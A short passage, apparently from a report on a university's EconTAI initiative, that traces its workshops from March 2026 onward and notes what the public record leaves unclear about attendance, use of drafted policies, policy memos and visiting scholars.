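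The earliest EconTAI workshop with a known date is the one planned for March 2026, seven months after the launch. By September, Cole was describing workshops across the university, which suggests that the outreach had grown. She does not say how many there had been, when they took place or who attended. No public account shows whether anyone used the policies that participants drafted. It is also unclear from the university's later descriptions of EconTAI whether it produced the policy memos or hosted the visiting scholars planned in 2025.
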